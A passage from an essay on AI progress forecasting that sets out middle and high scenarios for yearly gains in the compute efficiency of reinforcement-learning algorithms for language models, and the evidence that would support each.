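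The middle scenario requires RL algorithms to improve about as fast as language-model training as a whole. Its rate of roughly threefold a year is close to the 3.5 from Whitfill and colleagues and somewhat below the 4.5 from Redwood Research. Those two rates include improvements in network design, which also reduce the compute RL needs, but they include other gains that don't. RL for language models is newer than pre-training, so it may have more easy improvements left. To support this scenario, developers would have to find roughly threefold compute savings every year in full-scale comparisons against well-tuned baselines, since a single gain of that size would support it for only one year.

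The high scenario matches the tenfold yearly rate that Anson Ho gives for all training in his essay for Epoch AI. MIRI's even higher rates describe catching up with existing capabilities, not progress at the frontier. For RL to improve tenfold every year at the frontier, researchers would probably need methods that keep making the scaling curve steeper, or AI systems that generate good tasks with little compute. New models would be evidence of this if they matched last year's RL gains with a tenth of the RL compute, starting from a similar base model and without learning from a stronger one. If generating tasks uses a lot of compute, the comparison has to include it.
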